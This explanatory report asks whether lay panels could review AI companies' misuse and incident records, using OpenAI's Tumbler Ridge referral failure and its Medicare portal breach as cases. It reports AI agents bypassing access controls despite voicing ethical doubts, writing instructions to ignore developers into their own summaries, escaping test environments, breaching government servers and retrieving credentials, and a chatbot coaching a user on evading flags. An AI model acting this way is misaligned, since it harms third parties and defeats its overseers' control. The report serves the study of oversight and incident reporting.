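# Can lay panels usefully review AI companies' misuse and incident data?

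## What AI companies record about misuse and incidents, and who sees it

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents keep records of what goes wrong with them. Some records describe misuse, such as a user asking a chatbot for help with a fraud or an attack, and include what the user did and how the company responded. Others describe problems with the software, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites) breaking into a site while doing a harmless job. Employees read the records and decide whom to ban, when to call the police and what to repair. The public mostly sees the companies' own summaries.

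When an AI company decides whether to report a user to the police, a mistake can lead to an innocent person losing their privacy or liberty, or to someone else's death. Police forces, hospitals and universities make similarly serious decisions, and many of them let outsiders without professional training review some of those decisions. Whether a panel of such people could usefully review an AI company's records with identifying details removed depends first on what the records contain, how many there are and who reads them now.

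### Misuse and incidents

A misuse report is a company's record of a user trying to do harm with its AI system, and of what the company did about it. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, banned a cluster of accounts originating in Russia. Their operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT did what the operators asked, and the problem was their purpose. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

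An incident is an event in which an AI system itself caused harm or nearly did, whatever the user intended. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one from June 2026. An internal OpenAI model was working on a research task when a government website blocked its request for data. The model got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed figures. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, but it went ahead anyway. A second model, which OpenAI used to grade the task, did not consistently mark the behaviour down, which matters because grades in training shape what a model does next time.

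Misuse reports and incident files pose different problems for an outside reader. Judging a misuse report usually depends on what a person meant and how dangerous they are, and the evidence is a private conversation. An incident file contains less about private individuals and more about engineering and security, which a company may want to keep from competitors and hackers.

### From a flag to the police

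OpenAI's company post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a call to the police. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as "threat"), larger reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When one of these systems detects a signal, the account is flagged, meaning that software or a person has marked it for human review.

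A trained reviewer then looks at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. Reviewers work in secure systems, have limited access to user information and must follow confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, pass it on for more detailed human review, or find that the user broke OpenAI's policies.

If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the appeal itself. Most enforcement involves only the company and the user.

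In a small subset of cases, where there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk against structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. It makes a referral, meaning it reports the user to the police or another authority, when the conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not spelled out a target, a means and a time. OpenAI published this process days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting police to an account it had banned before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). Parents are the other outsiders who may hear of a case. Since July 2026, those who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT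 teen safety*).

OpenAI describes its own procedure here without giving error rates, the number of reviewers or the text of the structured criteria. It stresses that a single message can look harmless while a long conversation, or several, reveals a pattern. A panel that read only excerpts would therefore be judging different material from the company's reviewers. In a long conversation, however, a person can still be recognisable after the company has removed their name.

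### What the companies publish

The largest published number concerns child safety. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline between January and June 2026, about 700 a day. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, and US law requires online services to report to it any apparent child sexual abuse material they find.

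Referrals over violence are far rarer. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Published incidents are rarer still. Forlini counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents on OpenAI's disclosure page as of 16 October 2026.

These three numbers cannot be used to rank how often each thing happens. Software can recognise a known illegal image without help, while recognising a threat takes human judgement, and the 19 agent cases are those that OpenAI found and chose to publish. The unit of counting also varies. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a case in which a model wrote instructions to ignore its developers into its own working summaries. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and published them as one incident.

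OpenAI gave almost no detail with the referral figure. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what OpenAI left out: which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, how the total compares with earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations it was drawn from. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories in support. In one, police in Brazil had arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around 20 June, and the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was counting. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI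 gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

Governments also request data from OpenAI. In the first half of 2026 they made 146 requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests, up from 75, 224 and 10 in the previous half-year. OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests from that earlier period.

Companies report misuse by organised groups mainly in threat reports, which describe selected cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. These reports are informative about methods, but they don't show how many cases the company reviewed and left unpublished, or how many bans were mistakes. One company's records can also miss part of a campaign. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's report notes that the people behind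 such campaigns may use several AI models at different stages.

Incident records have been patchier. OpenAI had treated misbehaviour by its models "largely as a research question", according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and described it in technical documents. That changed after July 2026, when models under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even then, OpenAI was slow to find out what its agents had done. In October it added four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

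Outside researchers led by a group named the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outsiders also keep lists of incidents, such as the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which has 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception.

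Under the procedure OpenAI announced in September, any employee may flag a suspected incident for review by the safety and alignment teams. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer, and legal or security duties can delay publication. Everyone who decides in this procedure works for OpenAI, including the senior leaders to whom an overruled employee can take the matter. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

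OpenAI has promised something closer to case files. It will publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with "anonymized examples" of violence-related harm and supporting data. The first report will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI will choose the examples, and, as Rijo observes, it has named no metrics and will itself decide which findings are "meaningful".

### What the law requires, and who receives it

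The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report any "serious incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not cover near misses. Article 73 of the Act sets a reporting deadline of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

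Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, national authorities receive reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office now supervises the system and receives the serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

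As of December 2026, these duties apply only in part. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Amendments that came into force a few days earlier delayed the main duties on high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it is not obvious how far the reporting duty binds companies whose other duties have yet to begin.

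OpenAI has already filed a serious incident report that the EU AI Act may not have required, according to a training firm's blog post, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, about safety incidents.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke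 this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

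Most of what the companies record falls outside these definitions. The hospital data download harmed nobody's health and, according to the published facts, did not involve deceiving OpenAI, so it fits none of California's four headings and probably not the European definition either. The same is true when OpenAI bans a user for describing an attack. None of the three laws requires a company to report someone to the police merely for what they typed, so OpenAI set its own threshold for referrals.

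As Sidhu and colleagues and the law firms describe them, the three laws send reports to officials, not lay people. The widest audience in Europe is the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which received an overview of AI developments, including incidents, from the AI Office on 16 November 2026. Its members are stakeholders, and the co-chairs they elected that day come from a digital rights organisation and an AI analytics company. OpenAI's account of its review process mentions psychologists, psychiatrists, and experts on civil liberties and law enforcement. The evaluators AI companies have begun to admit to their offices are also specialists. OpenAI's published procedures for flagged accounts and for incidents give lay people no role in either.

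### Proposals for better reporting

Researchers have proposed several designs for AI incident reporting, in which the public mostly serves as witnesses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes combining three channels: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate major incidents, modeled on the boards that investigate transport accidents. CSET bases its argument for several channels partly on American healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reporting produced incomplete data that nobody could compare.

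In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not foreseen the problem, and it withdrew the update within about a week, after users complained loudly online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) begin *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* with this episode, but they worry about faults that draw little attention online or affect only a few people. They want a standing system that collects individual reports about one product, looks for patterns over time, and commits whoever runs it to act on certain findings. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects already works this way.

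Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered service failures, which customers may notice more easily than, say, an agent quietly copying a database.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, among them aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It distinguishes two purposes of a reporting system, learning from failures and holding somebody responsible for them. Few systems manage both, because people stop reporting candidly once a report can bring a fine. The US aviation regulator keeps at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to airport staff. A lay panel would face the same choice between the two purposes. The company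 has a reason to record less if the panel's findings can lead to penalties, but it can ignore findings that have no consequences.

### Lay panels and three tests

From here on, "lay panel" means a standing group that reviews an organisation's records or decisions and whose members mostly neither work for the organisation nor belong to the profession under review. For an AI company, that rules out a board of security researchers, even an independent one.

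Three kinds of outsider sit on review bodies. A lay member, such as a retired bus driver on a hospital ethics committee, has no professional training in the field. A representative of an affected group, such as the parent of a teenager whom a chatbot harmed, speaks for people with a stake in the outcome and may know the subject very well. An outside expert, such as a psychiatrist who assesses threats, brings professional knowledge from beyond the company. Companies sometimes offer one in place of another. This matters because experts can catch technical errors that the others would miss, but they tend to share the assumptions of the profession whose work they are checking.

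The same three tests apply to every body examined in the rest of this report. Information access is what reviewers may see, who selects it, and whether they can demand more. For flagged accounts, it matters a lot whether reviewers see the flags the company dismissed. A panel that read only banned users' files could find people the company had treated too harshly, but not dangerous people whose flags it had dismissed.

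Capture happens when a reviewer comes to serve the body it reviews. It can result from appointments, money, reliance on that body for information, or habit, even when everyone acts in good faith. The things to check are who chooses the members, who pays them, who can remove them, and whether they can publish without permission.

Influence is a change in a decision or policy that would not have happened without the reviewers. It is the hardest of the three to establish, and organisations often report an adoption rate instead, which is the share of a reviewer's recommendations that the reviewed body says it accepts. If a panel makes 50 recommendations and the company accepts 45, the adoption rate is 90%. But if the company had already planned 40 of the 45 changes, the panel caused at most five, and fewer if the company did not make all five. A panel can also raise its adoption rate by recommending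 only changes the company will readily accept.

Adoption rates can also understate a panel's influence. A company might adopt only one of a panel's ten recommendations, but that one could change how it handles every referral. Staff may decide cases more carefully when they know outsiders will read the files, and this influence never appears in a recommendation. Measuring influence requires evidence of what the organisation would otherwise have done, such as dated internal plans, the conduct of a similar organisation without a panel, or a clear change in decisions when the panel began work.

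## Two OpenAI cases: an account not reported to police and a breached health portal

In 2026 the public learned of two OpenAI decisions that a lay panel might have reviewed. In the first, the company banned a user over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and she later killed eight people. In the second, it discovered that one of its AI agents had broken into an Australian government health website, and took about four weeks to tell the government. Neither case had a panel, so the three tests can't be applied to a reviewer. But the cases can still help show which decisions needed expert knowledge, which ones an ordinary person could have judged, and whether an outsider could have stepped in early enough to matter.

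### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's automated systems flagged her ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo from McGill University researchers to two Canadian ministers. OpenAI banned the account that month, eight months before the shooting, but did not refer it to the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. The company told the police about her messages only after the shooting.

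OpenAI does not dispute the ban, the second account or its failure to alert the police, for which Altman apologised. What happened inside the company in June 2025 is much less certain. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to tell the police after the ban and that the company decided against it. Owen and Hayes also describe a debate among employees.

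Lawsuits reported in early September claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the veteran political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police, and that executives cared more about the company's image than about safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. The province alleges negligence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, says that victims and their families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable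 person.

OpenAI also told the court that the plaintiffs had quoted the conversations selectively. By its count, the chatbot refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. These numbers are evidence that the chatbot's safeguards often worked, but also that she asked many times. A reviewer who saw all the refusals together might worry much more than one who read a single exchange.

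Less is known about the second account. Mark Follman, an editor at the American magazine Mother Jones, read large parts of the chat history and spoke to unnamed sources. He reported that ChatGPT explained to her why OpenAI had flagged the first account, and advised her to present violent content as fictional so that it would "never get flagged again". OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. This is a serious gap because it leaves unclear whether the detection systems missed the account or a person dismissed a flag, which would be a second failure of human judgement.

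### New criteria for telling the police

Two weeks after the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa. He said ministers came away disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, and the justice minister threatened new legislation. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, then wrote to Solomon that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a means and a time to ChatGPT. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account today.

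That statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI made it knowing what the user went on to do. The company has published no test of whether its reviewers would pick out the same conversations from among similar ones without knowing the outcome.

The date of the change also matters, but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. O'Leary wrote that the company had been refining its criteria with outside experts over the past several months. If OpenAI loosened the criteria after the shooting, the shooting and the ministers' pressure probably caused it. If it loosened them earlier, then for some time it had a rule under which it would have reported her, and did not recheck the people it had banned under the old one. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to go back and reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer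 it to the RCMP, Canada's national police, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

### The dispute over the chat logs

In the lawsuits, OpenAI and Altman also wanted the court to keep the conversation logs secret. They cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications.

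On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected all three arguments, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Corley ordered the release of most of the material on 8 December.

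She let the parties withhold only the conversations with tactical advice on making explosives or other weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

A company asked to show chat logs to a lay panel would probably raise similar objections. Corley's ruling doesn't settle whether they would succeed there, since it concerns documents filed in court, where American law favours public access. The user in her case is also dead and publicly named, whereas a living user whom OpenAI banned and never reported has a much stronger claim to privacy. Still, her order separates dangerous passages from merely disturbing ones, and a panel's rules would need to do the same.

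### The breach of the Medicare portal

In the second case, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

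After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the model turned to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model discovered that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's list of what followed: the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

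OpenAI's agents also collected data from three other Australian bodies in ways that are harder to classify. On a Victorian health agency's system, they used an access key that the agency had left exposed. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. Deciding whether something counts as a breach can therefore require more than a log of what the software did.

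### How Australia found out

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. They found it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. They told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after recording the breach and 83 days after it happened. They sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Earlier in September, Altman had met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, who said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

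OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even after the delay, its account was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

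The Australian government was also slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

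Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI apologised and tightened the network restrictions and monitoring around its research models. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to Australian lawmakers that the company had handled the matter badly (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

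The government also commissioned a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It judges both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also criticises the government, which had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and struggled to recognise a novel incident of this kind. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The third is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents.

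This review came closest to outside scrutiny in either case, but officials ran it. Services Australia took part even though the review covered its own handling of the email. The reviewers were still willing to criticize the government, but a panel of outsiders would have found it easier to ask why the agency read its security inbox once a day.

### Value judgements and technical judgements

One way to sort the decisions in these files is to ask whether two people who agreed on every relevant fact could still reasonably disagree about what to do. If so, the disagreement is about values. If not, the judgement is technical, and someone with the right training and evidence will usually make it better.

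| Decision | Technical part | Value part |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the shooter's first account | Did her messages break OpenAI's rules? | How much talk of violence should the service tolerate? |
| Make no referral | How likely was she to attack someone, and how soon? | How likely must an attack be before police hear about a user's private conversations? |
| Overrule the staff who wanted a referral | Whose assessment of the risk was sounder? | Who should have the last word, and may the company's reputation count? |
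| Loosen the referral criteria | Do people who plan attacks usually mention a target, a means and a time? | How many mistaken referrals are acceptable? |
| Ask the court to seal the logs | Which passages would help someone make a weapon? | Does the public's interest in the case outweigh privacy? |
| Let an experimental model use the live internet | Could OpenAI contain it or notice in time? | What risk may a company impose on websites that never agreed to it? |
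| Finish investigating before telling Australia | How reliable were the early findings? | Should the victim hear something uncertain early or something complete late? |
| Report the breach through a public inbox | Who reads the inbox, and how often? | How senior a person is owed the news? |
| Tell Australia that there was no evidence of access to credentials | Had the model in fact retrieved any? | How openly should a company admit what it has not yet checked? |

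Every decision in the table has both parts, but the balance varies a lot. Whether the model had retrieved credentials is almost wholly a technical question, because someone has to read the server logs and know what they mean. But a person needs no computing knowledge to think that a website's owner should be told quickly about a break-in.

The referral decision is the hardest to split into expert estimates and value judgements, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 of 10,000 flagged users will go on to attack somebody. An assessment method that picks out nine of them, and wrongly picks out 1% of everyone else, leads to about 109 referrals, around 100 of them for people who would have hurt nobody. Estimating such figures is a job for specialists in threat assessment, and OpenAI has not published its own. Choosing whether to send the police to 100 harmless people in order to reach nine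 dangerous ones is a value judgement, and a psychiatrist has no special authority over it.

OpenAI's standard for a referral, "imminent and credible", obscures the difference between estimating a risk and deciding whether to act on it. An expert can only estimate that the risk is, for example, one in 50. Somebody else must decide whether that is credible enough to call the police. OpenAI's own employees made that decision in June 2025, and if the lawsuits are right, the public affairs staff among them prevailed.

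### What a panel could have done beforehand

A panel could not have made the June 2025 decision. If a threat is imminent, the company has only hours to act, and part-time members cannot meet that fast. But a panel could have influenced the rule that OpenAI's staff applied, and it could have read the file during the eight months that followed.

Changing the rule would have been easier, because a lay member needs no case file to ask whether a user must name a target, a means and a time before OpenAI calls the police. That is a good question for people outside the company. OpenAI no longer requires all three, and a panel might have urged that change, but there is no guarantee that it would have. A panel meeting in early 2025, with no shooting in mind, might have worried more about police arriving at the homes of teenagers who write violent fiction. A panel that knew of someone like the Brazilian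 farmer, held for 54 days after an OpenAI referral, might have asked for stricter criteria.

OpenAI reviews far more accounts than any panel could read, so a random sample would very probably have missed this one. A better rule would send the panel every case in which safety staff recommended a referral and were overruled. OpenAI could find those cases in its records without having to predict what a user would do. If staff had urged a referral here and been overruled, the rule could have put the file in front of outsiders by the autumn of 2025, and they could have asked OpenAI to reconsider. OpenAI has not published how many such cases there are, so it is hard to say whether a panel could keep up with them.

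That rule works only if the panel sees the internal discussion as well as the conversation. From a file containing only the user's messages, the ban and the words "no referral", members could not learn who had objected or why. They also could not judge the lawsuits' central claim, that concern for the company's image decided the matter. Companies may find the internal discussion harder to share than the chat logs, since it embarrasses their managers rather than their users.

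Even then, nobody has shown that a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on. A panel could have improved the chance of a warning, which is worth having, but that doesn't show it would have saved eight lives.

A lay panel could have done less to prevent the Medicare breach. It would not have found the flaw in the Australian server or predicted that a model looking up spending on skin medicines would exploit it. Weeks before the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI, which has its own specialists, also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Lay members would have needed an expert to explain why those early reports mattered. They could still have asked why an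 experimental model with fewer safeguards had access to the open internet, and who would be responsible for the damage.

A panel could have helped most between 12 August and 10 September. OpenAI knew about the breach by then and mainly had to decide whom to tell and how soon. Any sensible person shown the record in mid-August would have asked whether the Australians knew. To ask in time, the panel would have needed to hear of incidents when staff first recorded them. If OpenAI had waited to tell the panel until its investigation was complete, as it did with Australia, members would have learned of the breach too late to change anything.

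### What only a later review could add

Some questions can be answered only after harm has occurred. A panel reviewing the Medicare breach could have compared the September email with the statement OpenAI published 18 days later and insisted that the company explain how the credentials went unnoticed the first time. Its members wouldn't have needed to read server logs. After Tumbler Ridge, a panel could have established when the referral criteria changed, whether any system flagged the second account, and who made the final decision in June 2025. Ministers and journalists have asked OpenAI the first two questions but have not received a public answer.

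Outsiders eventually got much of the evidence, but only because of a disaster or a scandal. Reporters obtained the logs from sources, a senator's request made the Australian emails public, and a judge ordered the release of the chats almost ten months after the shooting. A standing panel with a right to demand files could have started work within weeks and looked at cases that never reached the news.

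Later review has its own weakness, because the reviewers know how the case ended. Violent messages look like an obvious warning when the person who wrote them went on to kill eight people, but the same messages would look like fantasy, or a teenager in distress, if the writer had later done nothing. To judge fairly whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, reviewers would also need to read the files of other users it banned that summer for similar conversations but did not report, most of whom presumably hurt nobody.

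## Anonymising and sampling case files for outside readers

Most of the people OpenAI banned in the summer of 2025 are presumably alive, and none of them agreed to let a panel read their chats. To compare their cases with the Tumbler Ridge account, a panel would need anonymised files, with identifying details removed or made vaguer. Someone would also have to decide which files the panel gets.

### From a chat record to an anonymised file

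In an invented case, a 17-year-old apprentice in a fishing town of 3,000 people tells a chatbot over several weeks how much he hates the foreman at the town's only boatyard. One night he asks how long the police take to get there. Software flags the account, and a reviewer has to decide whether the apprentice is dangerous.

The company can start by deleting names, phone numbers and email addresses, which software does easily. But if a file describes an apprentice at a small town's only boatyard, many people in the town could still identify him.

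So the company can also generalise, replacing precise details with vaguer ones. The apprentice becomes "a teenager learning a trade in a small coastal town", and a stranger would now struggle to find him. But the panel can no longer tell how remote the boatyard is, which matters because his question about the police is more worrying if the nearest officer is an hour away.

A summary removes much more. If the panel reads only that "a teenage user expressed hostility towards a supervisor and asked about police response times", it can't see his jokes, his wording or the chatbot's replies, and it has to trust whoever wrote the summary.

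Finally, the company can report group totals instead of individual cases. It might state that 212 users expressed anger at a colleague and asked about the police, and leave out any group with fewer than 50 people. Under a related standard called k-anonymity, each person's record looks the same as those of at least k − 1 others. Grouping protects the apprentice well, but the panel can no longer review the decision about him.

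### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Clio, a tool built by Anthropic, automates the summarising and grouping, so nobody has to read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, while leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. On 19,476 artificial chats, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

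Clio is good at finding patterns. It exposed a network of accounts that were producing search-engine keywords in bulk, although no single conversation broke the rules. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and a person planning an attack is usually a single example. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch abusers, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to accounts. An outside panel would get the version with these protections on, which hides individuals.

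Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that opened the tool to teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules. It altered or withheld the categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These categories made up less than 5% of each study.

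The pilot also showed that a summary is hard to check without the original. Claude's answers depend on how a question is worded, and Anthropic concedes that errors are "hard to catch" because nobody can read the conversations. The teams practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the categories with the text, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

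The errors can also consistently overstate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Claude's instructions encourage it to describe harm clearly. A description may label ordinary help with a legal question "uncredentialed legal advice". If a panel were judging whether a company had banned people unfairly, summaries like these would make the bans look more justified than they were.

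The privacy protection has mostly held up. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the pilot's data, and the team could not identify any user. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking their own copy of Clio by planting chats among the data. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack far too difficult to be worthwhile, since an outsider would not know when to plant the chats or what questions the researchers were studying. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers running a study, or people they know, might have this information. A lay panel that announced its questions in advance would also make the attack easier, because outsiders would then know what was being studied.

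### Why free text resists anonymisation

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries for researchers. More than 650,000 people had made them over three months, and AOL had replaced each person's name with a number. But each number still linked all of one person's searches, and people search for their own town, relatives and illnesses. The New York Times traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it, and it is still available.

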